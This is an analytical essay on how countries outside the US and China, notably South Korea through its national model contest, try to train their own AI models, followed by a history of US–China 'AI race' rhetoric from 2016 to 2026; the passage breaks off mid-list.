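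Motif's model could do a great deal of useful work but was still well short of the frontier, so whether Motif had "entered" AI depends on whether entry requires a frontier model.

### Four kinds of entry

| Kind of entry | Example | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | National University of Singapore, 13th at NeurIPS 2025 | Salaries, plus perhaps $10,000 of computing for a paper |
| Adapting an open-weight model | First version of K2 Think (UAE), which started from Alibaba's Qwen | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |
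| Training a model from scratch | Motif 3 (South Korea) | $15 million |
| Reaching the frontier | Grok 4 (United States) | $850 million for one training run |

The figure for a paper is based on the assumed cost of renting eight good chips for a month at $2 an hour each. Some papers need far more computing, and theoretical ones need almost none.

A team that adapts a model downloads someone else's weights and trains them further, for example on a local language or on medical records. The table's cost for adapting a model is based on the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for turning V3 into R1. A team that trains from scratch starts with random weights and chooses the design and the data itself. The cost for Grok 4 is the rough estimate calculated at V3's rate.

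Training a model from scratch costs about 50 times as much as adapting an existing one, and a frontier run costs over 50 times as much again. A newcomer can still afford a frontier run. xAI started only in 2023 and built Grok 4, but it started in the United States, which has the most chips, investors and experienced engineers. No newcomer from outside the United States and China has matched it.

### South Korea's contest

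South Korea started with more advantages than most late entrants. Naver, SK Telecom and LG had all trained language models before ChatGPT, and Samsung and SK Hynix make the memory that AI chips need. Its universities' presence at NeurIPS was also growing quickly.

In June 2025 the South Korean government announced a contest to build a model that Korean organisations could train, modify and run without relying on a foreign laboratory. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Fifteen groups of companies applied, and in August the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to assess them about every six months, each time dropping one and giving its resources to the others, until two remained.

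The support covered chips, data and people. According to Kan and colleagues, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could use. It also offered each team $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. The whole contest had a budget of about $350 million.

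In the first round, in January 2026, LG's K-EXAONE had the best result on 10 of 13 tests, according to The Korea Times (2026). NC AI came last and was eliminated as planned. But the government disqualified Naver too, because its model used parts of Alibaba's Qwen to process images and sound. Naver replied that it had its own versions and could swap them in at any time. The government had not made clear which foreign components a team could use. After the teams submitted their models, it decided that they could copy a foreign design but had to train every part themselves. Motif then joined through a second call for entrants. It had trained its first model, with 2.6 billion parameters, only the previous June.

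The second round ended on 18 August 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert assessments for 35 and user evaluations for 25 (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points.

| Team | Model | Index score | Index points (out of 25) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | 11.75 | Out |
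| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 37 | 9.25 | Through |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 8.75 | Through |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 7.75 | Through |

Motif 3 finished last in the contest, although it ranked tenth in the world on the index and first among models from outside the United States and China. Motif filed an objection, asked for the detailed scores, and complained that the scoring formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG to about four points (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

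The shrinkage comes from dividing each index score by four, which is how the table calculates the points. This treats 100 as the top mark, although no model in the world was near 100. If the ministry had instead given the best entrant all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, LG would have received 16.5 and Motif's lead would have been 8.5 points, which might have changed the result.

The other 15 benchmark points came from a Korean government agency, according to the Korean news report *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026). The four teams averaged 22.5 benchmark points overall, which leaves about 13 out of 15 for the agency's tests. Those tests were evidently too easy to separate the teams. The gap between first and last was four points on benchmarks and five on user evaluations, so users influenced the result at least as much as the benchmarks did, even though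 user evaluations officially carried less weight.

Those evaluations are hard to check. Kan and colleagues report that users knew whose model they were testing, which may have favoured famous companies, and that ten experts graded things like "future plans" and "ecosystem impact". The ministry replied that the teams had agreed to the criteria in advance and that Motif 3 was less ready for practical use. It had also asked Artificial Analysis whether any team had tuned its model to the index, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

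The ministry's aim was reasonable, since a national model that nobody uses has little value. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University argues that a foreign index should count for 20% to 30% at most, or the national budget will go towards climbing a foreign leaderboard. The index, at 25 points, was already within that range. But Lee also wants developers to show usability with numbers that others can reproduce, such as response times and running costs (서, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*), a standard the second round did not meet.

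### How good are the Korean models?

Kim (2026) reports in *AAII* that Artificial Analysis called South Korea a clear third in AI after the United States and China. Besides Motif 3, South Korea had Upstage's Solar Pro 4, which scored 42 points and is a separate model from the contest entry. Money Today (2026) reports that these two models had the highest scores from outside the United States and China. Mistral has released Large 4 since that ranking, and Artificial Analysis has changed its index, so South Korea's third place may no longer be so clear.

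The index changes too often to show progress over time. In late 2025, Motif's earlier 12.7-billion-parameter model scored 45, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark*. Motif 3 is about 25 times as large but scored only two points more, because the tests had become harder. K-EXAONE scored 32 in January 2026, but Artificial Analysis' later page, *K-EXAONE*, gives it an estimated 14. A target such as "95% of the leading models" therefore means little unless the government also names the test and the date.

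The four contest scores come from version 4.1.1 of the index, according to Edaily, and are comparable with other scores from the same summer. Willison describes a chart on which DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a very cheap model dated 31 July, had 50 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April, had about as many or fewer. Motif 3 was therefore probably close to Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI placed slightly below a Google model from November 2025. This suggests that Motif 3 was about eight months behind the frontier when it came out in July and about a year behind by December. The estimate is rough because it links two different indexes. It also reflects little of the model's Korean-language ability, since the index consists mainly of English text tasks, as Raschka notes of a later version.

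LG's result was disappointing, because it is a much larger company and had more than tripled the size of its model for the second round. Lim Woo-hyung, who helps to lead LG's laboratory, told 박 (2026), in *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전"*, that small models alone could not close the gap with the largest companies and that the modest gain was a stage LG had to go through. That may be right, because a very large training run teaches a team things a small one cannot. But Motif had only 768 Nvidia B200 chips and $17 million from investors, so size and money did not decide the ranking.

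### From a contest to a single large project

Three teams remain in the final round, which will leave two. Each team gets about 1,000 B200 chips for six months, at a cost of about 40 billion won ($30 million). If the chips ran at a third of their maximum speed throughout, a team could do about twice as many operations as were used to train Kimi K2.5, but a fortieth as many as were used to train Grok 4.

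Officials concluded that this was not enough. In October the government announced a separate "frontier AI" project and proposed investing 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in it, about ten times the contest's budget. Companies would have to match the money. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. The government would take shares in the project instead of giving grants, so that the public could benefit from any profits.

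The chip budget is about $290,000 per chip, several times what Mistral paid per chip in March. It presumably also covers buildings, power and running costs, or else the government expects to pay a very high price. Even if the new chips were no faster than the previous generation, 10,000 of them could repeat Kimi K2.5's training run in about eight days, but would need almost two years to repeat Grok 4's.

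The project's stated aim fits those numbers. In an interview in 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. He thinks South Korea can aim for a model close to the best Chinese open ones. So if the project succeeds, it would, despite its name, put the country a few months behind the frontier.

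Ryu also said companies and experts agreed that resources should be concentrated instead of spread among rivals. The contest had spread them out, and he admitted that it had left a stigma on the losers. According to *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026), the new project is open to companies that lost the contest or never entered it, so Motif could apply.

Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that South Korea needs both programmes, since companies and public bodies will prefer the frontier model if it works. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon answers that industry also needs cheaper, faster and more specialised models. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the original contest was also supposed to produce a frontier model, and that the frontier will be different again next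 year.

The timetable leaves little room for delay. The South Korean government plans to invite applications once parliament passes the 2027 budget in December and to choose the recipients around February (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). If work starts in March 2027 and the first model takes a year, it will have to match the Chinese models of 2028 rather than the ones officials had in mind when they set the goal.

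Much larger sums are going into the surrounding industry. President Lee Jae Myung proposed 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres in 2027 (Stan, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*, 2026). A state-backed fund plans to put another 10 trillion won or more into AI-related businesses that year (The Korea Herald, *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors*, 2026). These programmes may overlap, so adding the two figures could count some money twice.

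South Korea also announced $919 billion of data centre investment in July, with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity due by 2029 and 18.4 by 2035. Stanford HAI estimates that all the world's AI data centres had 29.6 gigawatts in 2025. Kan and colleagues consider the schedule achievable but expect the owners to sell much of the capacity to American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. South Korea could therefore host a great deal of computing without having a leading model of its own. It would also still buy nearly all its AI processors from Nvidia, because its own chip designers, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, are well behind.

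### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states began with few researchers but plenty of capital, land and energy. The UAE moved first. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models. It has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which means that training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6*ND* rule. Fifteen months later, DeepSeek trained a far better model, V3, with slightly fewer operations. Methods had improved in the meantime, but the UAE had evidently bought computing power before it had the experience to use it efficiently.

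The institute trained Falcon on chips that it rented from Amazon, so even this national model depended on an American supplier.

The country has since put more effort into attracting talent. MBZUAI, the AI university in Abu Dhabi, recruited its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and its model-building institute also has a laboratory in Silicon Valley. The university has recently moved from adapting existing models to training its own from scratch. Its first K2 Think started from a Chinese model, but MBZUAI (2026) describes K2 Think V2, released in January 2026, as fully sovereign because it uses the university's own base model. One of its partners was Cerebras, an American chip company.

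In September 2026 MBZUAI launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion parameters. The university announced that every model came with its weights, code and training data (MBZUAI, 2026), but the page for the largest one, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, listed the data and training code as still to come. If the university releases them, researchers elsewhere will be able to study the whole training process.

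The largest model scored 18 on version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index in November, compared with 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 26 for Mistral Large 4, according to Artificial Analysis' comparison of open-weight models (*오픈 웨이트 모델 비교*). The UAE can therefore train a large model from scratch but is still far from the frontier. The university reports much better results on AI agent benchmarks that it chose itself.

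Saudi Arabia started later. In May 2025 it set up Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, to build data centres and models. Its best-known model family, ALLaM, is for Arabic. Some early versions were built on Meta's Llama 2, and others were trained from scratch. That November comparison did not include ALLaM, so it is hard to say how far the models are from the frontier.

American export rules limit Saudi Arabia's and the UAE's plans. In November 2025 the United States allowed Saudi Arabia's Humain and G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. With that many chips, either company could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in about six and a half months, which few other late entrants could do, but the US government can refuse further orders. G42 had cut its ties with Chinese hardware suppliers before Microsoft invested $1.5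 billion in it in 2024.

The UAE and American companies are also building a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Energy is an advantage for the UAE, because many richer countries struggle to connect large data centres to their grids. As in South Korea, though, the main users may be foreign companies such as OpenAI.

### India

India published more than three times as many AI papers as South Korea in 2025, but it does not appear on Stanford HAI's chart of that year's notable models. Most of its leading researchers work abroad, and its large technology companies have earned their money mainly from services for foreign clients, which gave them less reason than Naver or LG had to fund their own models.

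In March 2024 India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme worth about $1.25 billion over five years. Much of the money pays for shared computing, with private companies supplying chips that start-ups and universities rent at a subsidised price. By late 2025 the programme offered about 38,000 chips at less than a dollar an hour each, about half the rental price DeepSeek assumed when estimating the training cost of V3. This helps many small teams publish research or adapt models, but it spreads the chips widely, an approach South Korean officials came to regret.

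The programme also supports a few larger efforts. It promised Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, 4,096 H100s for six months, or almost 18 million chip-hours. That is more than six times what V3's published training run used. Sarvam had adapted its earlier model, Sarvam-M, from a Mistral model. In February 2026 it presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch, with an emphasis on Indian languages.

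Neither model appears in the November comparison. A fair test would also cover Hindi, Tamil and other Indian languages, in which a leading American or Chinese model may be weaker or more expensive to use. Until somebody publishes such a test, it is safer to say that India has shown it can train a medium-sized model than to estimate how many months it is behind the frontier.

### Singapore, Japan and Canada

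Singapore is strong in research for a country of about six million people, but it has been more cautious about building models. In December 2023 the government announced S$70 million for a programme to develop language models for Southeast Asia. AI Singapore, the national programme in charge, trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, with up to seven billion parameters. It later built new versions on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. The country had the skills to continue alone, but adapting a much stronger model gave users better results for the money. SEA-LION therefore depends on other developers continuing to release good open-weight models.

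Japan was an early leader, but its share of AI papers has fallen by about two thirds since 2000. Since 2024 the government's GENIAC programme has helped companies pay for the computing to train models. Researchers also trained Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter model, on the national supercomputer Fugaku, whose Japanese-designed processors made the project unusually independent of American chips. Training it took less than 1% of the operations used to train DeepSeek's V3. Japan has no entry on the chart of notable models for 2025.

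Canada has struggled to turn its early research into companies. Hinton's group in Toronto helped start the deep learning boom, and in 2017 Canada became the first country with a national AI strategy. But Hinton and his two co-authors on the 2012 paper all went to work for Google. In 2025 Canada produced 1.7% of AI papers and one notable model. Its main developer of language models, Cohere, sells to businesses and does not try to match the largest American systems. In 2024 the federal government promised C$2 billion for computing power, which was a sensible response to a shortage but small compared with what a single American company spends in a year.

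### Africa and Latin America

Africa and Latin America together have more than a quarter of the world's people, but each publishes only about 1% of the world's AI papers. Gaps in the databases probably make these shares look somewhat too low, but they would still be small with better records.

In Africa and Latin America, most entry has been through research and adaptation. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, builds translation tools and datasets for languages that large companies have neglected. Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained a model for five African languages from scratch in 2024, but with only 400 million parameters. The Chilean research centre CENIA led institutions from across Latin America in building Latam-GPT, released in 2026, which adapts Meta's Llama 3.1 to the region's languages and culture.

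These projects are far from the frontier, but their developers were not aiming for it. A small model that handles isiZulu or Yoruba well can help people whom the best English-language model serves badly. The harder problem is keeping the work going. A short grant can pay to adapt a model once, but the base model is out of date within a year, and the team then has to find new money and often new people.

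### Depending on other people's weights

A developer that adapts an open-weight model can keep running it on its own computers but does not control the next version. If the original developer stops publishing new versions, the adapted model slowly falls behind, and a team that has only adapted models may not know how to build a replacement.

Licences can also limit what an adapter does. According to Kan and colleagues, the Kimi K3 licence requires a business that makes over $20 million a year from offering models as a service to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. This would matter to a national telecoms company that wanted to serve a whole country, though hardly to a university. Adapters also rarely see the training data, so they have trouble checking for hidden flaws or political bias.

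Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so Chinese policy matters a great deal. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

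Countries that have already downloaded a Chinese model can keep building on it. The risk is to future releases, because even a simple licence requirement lets the Chinese government refuse permission. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect. The draft has not stopped new releases so far. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, almost three weeks after the ministry published the draft.

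Companies can also close their models for commercial reasons. In November, Alibaba, whose Qwen models many teams have adapted, withheld the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

In the comparison by Artificial Analysis, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro leads with 46 points, and the best model from outside China, Inkling 2 Small from the American company Thinking Machines, has 31. The gap gives an idea of what an adapter would lose without new Chinese models. Most users would be set back by some months, and those who need only a small model by much less.

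### National models, specialising or pooling

Supporters of national models worry most about access. Kan and colleagues point out that the American government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 and that two OpenAI releases were also delayed. They think American companies may eventually stop selling direct access to their best models. A country with its own model and chips could still use AI in its hospitals and offices if that happened. It would also train engineers who can judge foreign systems, and it could choose data that suits its own languages and laws. A model like Motif 3 costs about $15 million, which most governments can afford.

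A country that wants to keep up would have to pay this price repeatedly, because a model a few months behind today will be a year behind by next summer unless someone trains another. Motif's figure also leaves out salaries and depends on a very good team, which most governments cannot assemble on demand. Users have little reason to choose a national model when V4 Flash, which scored higher than Motif 3, costs $0.14 per million input tokens. A government could require its own offices to use the national model, but they would get worse service in exchange for independence.

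A national model also mostly shifts a country's dependence from foreign models to foreign chips. Every country in this section relies mainly on American chip designs and Taiwanese manufacturing. Running a national model on foreign chips is still safer than renting a foreign model, because a supplier cannot easily take back delivered chips, but the country needs new chips every few years.

Countries can avoid part of this race by specialising. South Korea already has a strong position in memory chips, which gives it some bargaining power with Nvidia. Singapore has concentrated on regional languages, and Japan could build on robotics. Specialising makes most sense where a country has data or industrial experience that others lack, and less sense where a general model can soon do the same work, as has happened with many specialised translation and coding tools. A specialist also still needs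 a good general model to build on, so specialising works best while several suppliers of general models compete.

Countries could instead train a model together. A country with a thousandth of the world's AI computing power in 2025 would need almost three years for a training run as large as Grok 4's, but ten such countries together could do it in a little over three months. They would also avoid paying for ten nearly identical models. South Korean companies told their government that frontier work required pooling resources, even within one country.

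Countries that train a model together would face large practical difficulties. A training run works best when its chips are close together, so one member would have to host most of them and the others would have to trust it. Members would also argue over languages, security rules and whose companies could use the model first. The EU already has common institutions and a budget, yet its gigafactories will not be running before 2028. A new alliance between, say, Canada, Japan and Singapore would have to create its institutions and budget from scratch.

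Some developers already pool their work in a looser way. Motif, MBZUAI and the Swiss developers of Apertus publish their weights, and AI Singapore has adapted Apertus for its own region. Governments could strengthen this by funding models on condition that the licence is permanent and lets other countries use them commercially. These models would still be behind the best Chinese ones, but anyone who adapts open models would have an alternative if Chinese developers stopped releasing new ones.

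## 2016 to 2026: How rankings enter the story of an AI race

In October 2016 the White House published a research plan with a chart showing China ahead of the United States in deep learning papers, and news outlets soon ran headlines saying that China had overtaken the United States in AI. In September 2026 President Donald Trump insisted that the United States was ahead. By then China's lead in papers had grown much larger, but the best-known American statements about an AI race no longer relied on paper counts.

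### The 2016 chart

The chart appeared in the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates government research on computing. NITRD searched Web of Science on 30 August 2016 for publications that mentioned "deep learning" or "deep neural net" and sorted them by country. One chart included every result, and a second included only those cited at least once. NITRD concluded that the United States was "no longer leading the world in publication numbers", even among cited papers.

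The search does show that, but it was narrow. NITRD described the results as journal articles, so they may leave out conference papers. The search also missed papers that used other words for the same methods. Klinger and colleagues identified deep learning papers on arXiv by the words in their abstracts and found that the United States had published more of them than any other country.

Journalists read more into the second chart than it could support. Slashdot's *China Has Now Eclipsed The US in AI Research* quotes the Washington Post calling the quality of Chinese research "striking". But the chart excludes only papers that were never cited, and a single citation is very weak evidence of quality, since it can come from the author's own next paper.

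The headlines also dropped the qualifications. Futurism's headline was *China Has Overtaken the U.S. In AI Research*, but the article's first sentence says the lead was "at least" in articles mentioning two terms. The South China Morning Post more carefully reported a lead in the number of papers published each year. A few months later, *China's Artificial-Intelligence Boom* (2017) in The Atlantic repeated NITRD's finding alongside better evidence. China and the United States had nearly equal numbers of papers accepted at the 2017 meeting of AAAI, a major AI conference where reviewers select the papers.

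NITRD itself presented the charts as a sign that research was becoming more global and asked for long-term funding so that the United States could keep a leading position.

### China's plan for 2030

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan's stated aims included building a "first-mover advantage" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017) and making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

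The State Council ranked China second in the world in international papers and in patents, and admitted to weaknesses in basic theory and advanced chips. Within nine months, each government had described its own country as behind in publications, which makes it easier to ask for research money. Both could be right, because NITRD counted only deep learning while the State Council counted AI as a whole.

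*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history by the AI news outlet Transformer, traces American fears of losing the race back to this plan. Headlines from October 2016 show that the fear was slightly older, but the plan gave it a date and an official source. The plan's 2030 target shows what the Chinese government wanted, but it is not evidence of progress towards that goal.

Other leaders soon spoke in similar terms. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world" (CNAS, *Killer Apps*, 2019).

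### "China will win"

In April 2018 the British edition of Wired published an article titled "Why China will win the global race for complete AI dominance". Klinger and colleagues cite it as an example of a growing belief that China was winning because of its large technical workforce, internet companies and data. A country can have more of these resources than its rivals without using them better.

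Later that year the American edition of Wired published "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the phrase "AI cold war" to this article. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, also warned the US Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. According to Transformer, he was testifying after a scandal over users' data, when Facebook had good reason to fear new rules.

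The political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, published in The National Interest in 2019, that China was preparing a "generational advantage" in AI. He relied on a forecast by Cady and Etzioni, who extended past trends and expected China to overtake the United States in the most-cited half of AI papers in 2019, in the top tenth in 2020 and in the top 1% by 2025.

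The forecast is hard to check. CSET and ASPI disagree about the top 10% of papers. The United States still narrowly led mainland China on Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, but that list is a much stricter test than the top 1%, which would contain more than 2,000 papers. The trend was real, and China may have reached the top 1% on schedule.

Even a perfect forecast of citation trends would have been little help in predicting a generational advantage. Three years after Allison's article, an American company released ChatGPT and Chinese developers had to catch up, which nobody could have predicted from citation trends.

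Allison also wrote that China had filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States in the previous year, though he cautioned about raw numbers. Other patent counts put the United States ahead. Quartz reported one in which the United States owned 32% of machine-learning patents in 2017 and China 23%. A 2021 study cited by He and Heeks used patents and the market value of companies to argue that the United States dwarfed China.

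### What the 2018 study said about the race

Klinger and colleagues wrote twice that their findings "echo" the public story. They found China "in the ascendant", Canada, Singapore and South Korea also doing well, and European countries falling behind.

The results support the story of an AI race less than they seem to, because the story already relied partly on counts of papers. They also fit it less well than the remark suggests. China was already specialised in deep learning before the boom, and several smaller countries were gaining ground, so the results did not look much like a contest between two countries.

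Klinger and colleagues also planned to study co-authorship and citations, which they thought might reveal flows of ideas that contradicted "the narrative of a zero-sum global AI race". In a zero-sum contest, one side can gain only what the other loses. But when a Chinese researcher builds on an American paper, the American loses nothing and may later build on the result.

Gallo and colleagues have since done a study of this kind. Joint papers and citations between China and the United States have grown, though more slowly than chance would predict, and this growth is hard to reconcile with a strictly zero-sum race in research. But the countries with the most AI papers have mostly drifted apart. Gallo and colleagues argue that success now depends partly on continued cooperation from countries that work with both sides.

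### From leadership to dominance

In February 2019 Trump signed an order called "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) describes as the start of a national AI initiative. The order's title implied that the United States already led in AI, although less than three years earlier NITRD had shown it behind in deep learning papers. The title could still have been accurate if leadership meant companies or chips.

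A US national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned in 2021 that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people.

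The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing the country as racing for "global dominance" in AI. The plan adds that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It cites no ranking for this claim, and one would be hard to find because there is no agreed way to measure the size of an AI ecosystem.

Trump's statements of September 2026 were equally vague. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote two of them in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and "We are leading China, and all others". The second is true for notable models and computing power, false for papers and patents, and doubtful for leading researchers. Trump did not say which measure he meant, so no ranking could disprove the claim.

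Chinese leaders have used competitive language too. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and warned of its "unprecedented risks and challenges". China was more cautious about AGI in its five-year plan of March 2026, promising only to "explore development paths" towards it, according to Transformer.

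### The critics

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of a race from those of talking about one. Developers in a real race may cut corners on safety, and governments may drift into conflict. Talk of a race can have similar effects even when nobody is racing, because anyone who believes a rival has started has a reason to start too. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the language reflected some real changes, including companies' competition for scarce researchers and China's ambitious goals.

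Ó hÉigeartaigh later took a harder line. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance largely a fiction. He argues mainly that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and that Chinese leaders describe AI quite differently. He sees the real race to AGI as one between mostly American companies.

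Transformer's article, which draws on a joint paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives evidence for this. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on getting industries to use AI. China's economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government also has not pooled the country's chips in one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

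The last point is the most persuasive, since a project of that size would be hard to hide. Published plans are weaker evidence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that outsiders can't see the Chinese government's internal discussions and have to infer its intentions from public statements. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have also said they want to build AGI. "Fiction" therefore seems too strong a word for the competition between companies, even if it fits some claims about the Chinese state.

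Critics also ask who benefits from the story of an AI race. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited China in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Transformer recounts a report that OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that his claim was a sales pitch.

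*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes a similar pattern. Industry representatives frequently presented countries as competitors and linked American values to unrestricted AI development, and several senators later made the same link. This does not prove that the companies persuaded them, because some senators may have already held these views. The companies' claims could also be true even if they had a commercial motive for making them.

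Some critics have relied on rankings that did not hold up. To show that people exaggerate the Chinese threat, He and Heeks cite a count of notable models with 61 for the United States and 15 for China. By 2025 the count was 50 to 30. They also cite an index of government readiness for AI that put China 23rd in 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so a country can evidently rank low in this index and still build a model close to the best in the world.

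### The case that the competition is real

Defenders of the race story, or at least of a milder version of it, start from AI's military uses. According to a review by He and Heeks of 62 academic publications and a selection of policy documents, they argue that most AI has both civilian and military uses, that software is harder to contain than missiles, and that the American and Chinese armed forces are both investing in AI. China's army has a programme of "intelligentized warfare". The American scholar Michael Horowitz warned that the United States could take its superiority for granted and repeat the British navy's experience with the aircraft carrier.

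Drexel (2026) argues in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that American officials are right to focus on military and economic advantage, and adds that the winner will influence the technology's moral character. Graylin, who criticizes the race framing in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition and its risks are real but doubts that the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage.

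Almost everyone accepts that the United States and China compete in AI. They disagree about whether being first would bring lasting power, and about what China will do if the United States slows down.

Rendall and colleagues take seriously the possibility that winning an AI race would bring lasting power, but they still oppose racing. A country that races may lose, or may provoke a war, since AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and both sides could overestimate their chances. If the race leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, people could lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so American restraint could prevent a race rather than concede one.

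A defender can reply that this is very risky because it depends on reading China's intentions correctly. If China did try to build superintelligence in secret, a slower United States might find out too late. The rankings cannot settle this because they count published papers and announced models, which a secret project would not produce.

### Did race language change policy?

In January 2025 Axios reported that President Joe Biden's senior staff had privately described every move on AI as an attempt to stay ahead of China. This is fairly direct evidence of a motive for the chip controls of 2022 and later. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the controls raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China, so the belief in a race had practical consequences whether or not it was accurate.

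The evidence on funding is less direct. The US defence department's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while companies such as Palantir and Scale AI were warning about China and winning defence contracts. But AI also became much more capable in those years, and the department would probably have asked for more money anyway.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that R1 showed the decision was right. But R1 can't have prompted the decision, because Trump had promised during the election campaign to revoke the order.

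Companies have also used the race to oppose regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his published reasons mainly concerned the bill's focus on the largest models. Senator Ted Cruz argues in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) that beating China should take priority over regulating AI.

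These examples involve a general belief that China is close behind or ahead, but none shows a government changing its budget because of its place in a particular ranking. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) suggests a looser connection, in which constant comparison between China, the United States and Europe makes fear of inferiority a main motive for AI research. This motive is plausible but hard to separate from ordinary commercial ambition.

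Software could measure how often the media describe AI as a race. *RheFrameDetect* (2021) describes a program that looks for "competition frames" in news about AI. It would flag a sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek beating DeepMind in speech-processing contests, but not one about a trade war that doesn't involve AI. But the first sentence describes actual contests, so a rise in flagged sentences could reflect more contests as well as more race rhetoric.

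### A falling share with rising output

Race stories often treat a smaller share as a decline. With Stanford HAI's world totals, a country whose share fell from 20% to 10% between 2013 and 2024 would have published:

- 2013: 20% × 102,000 = 20,400 papers
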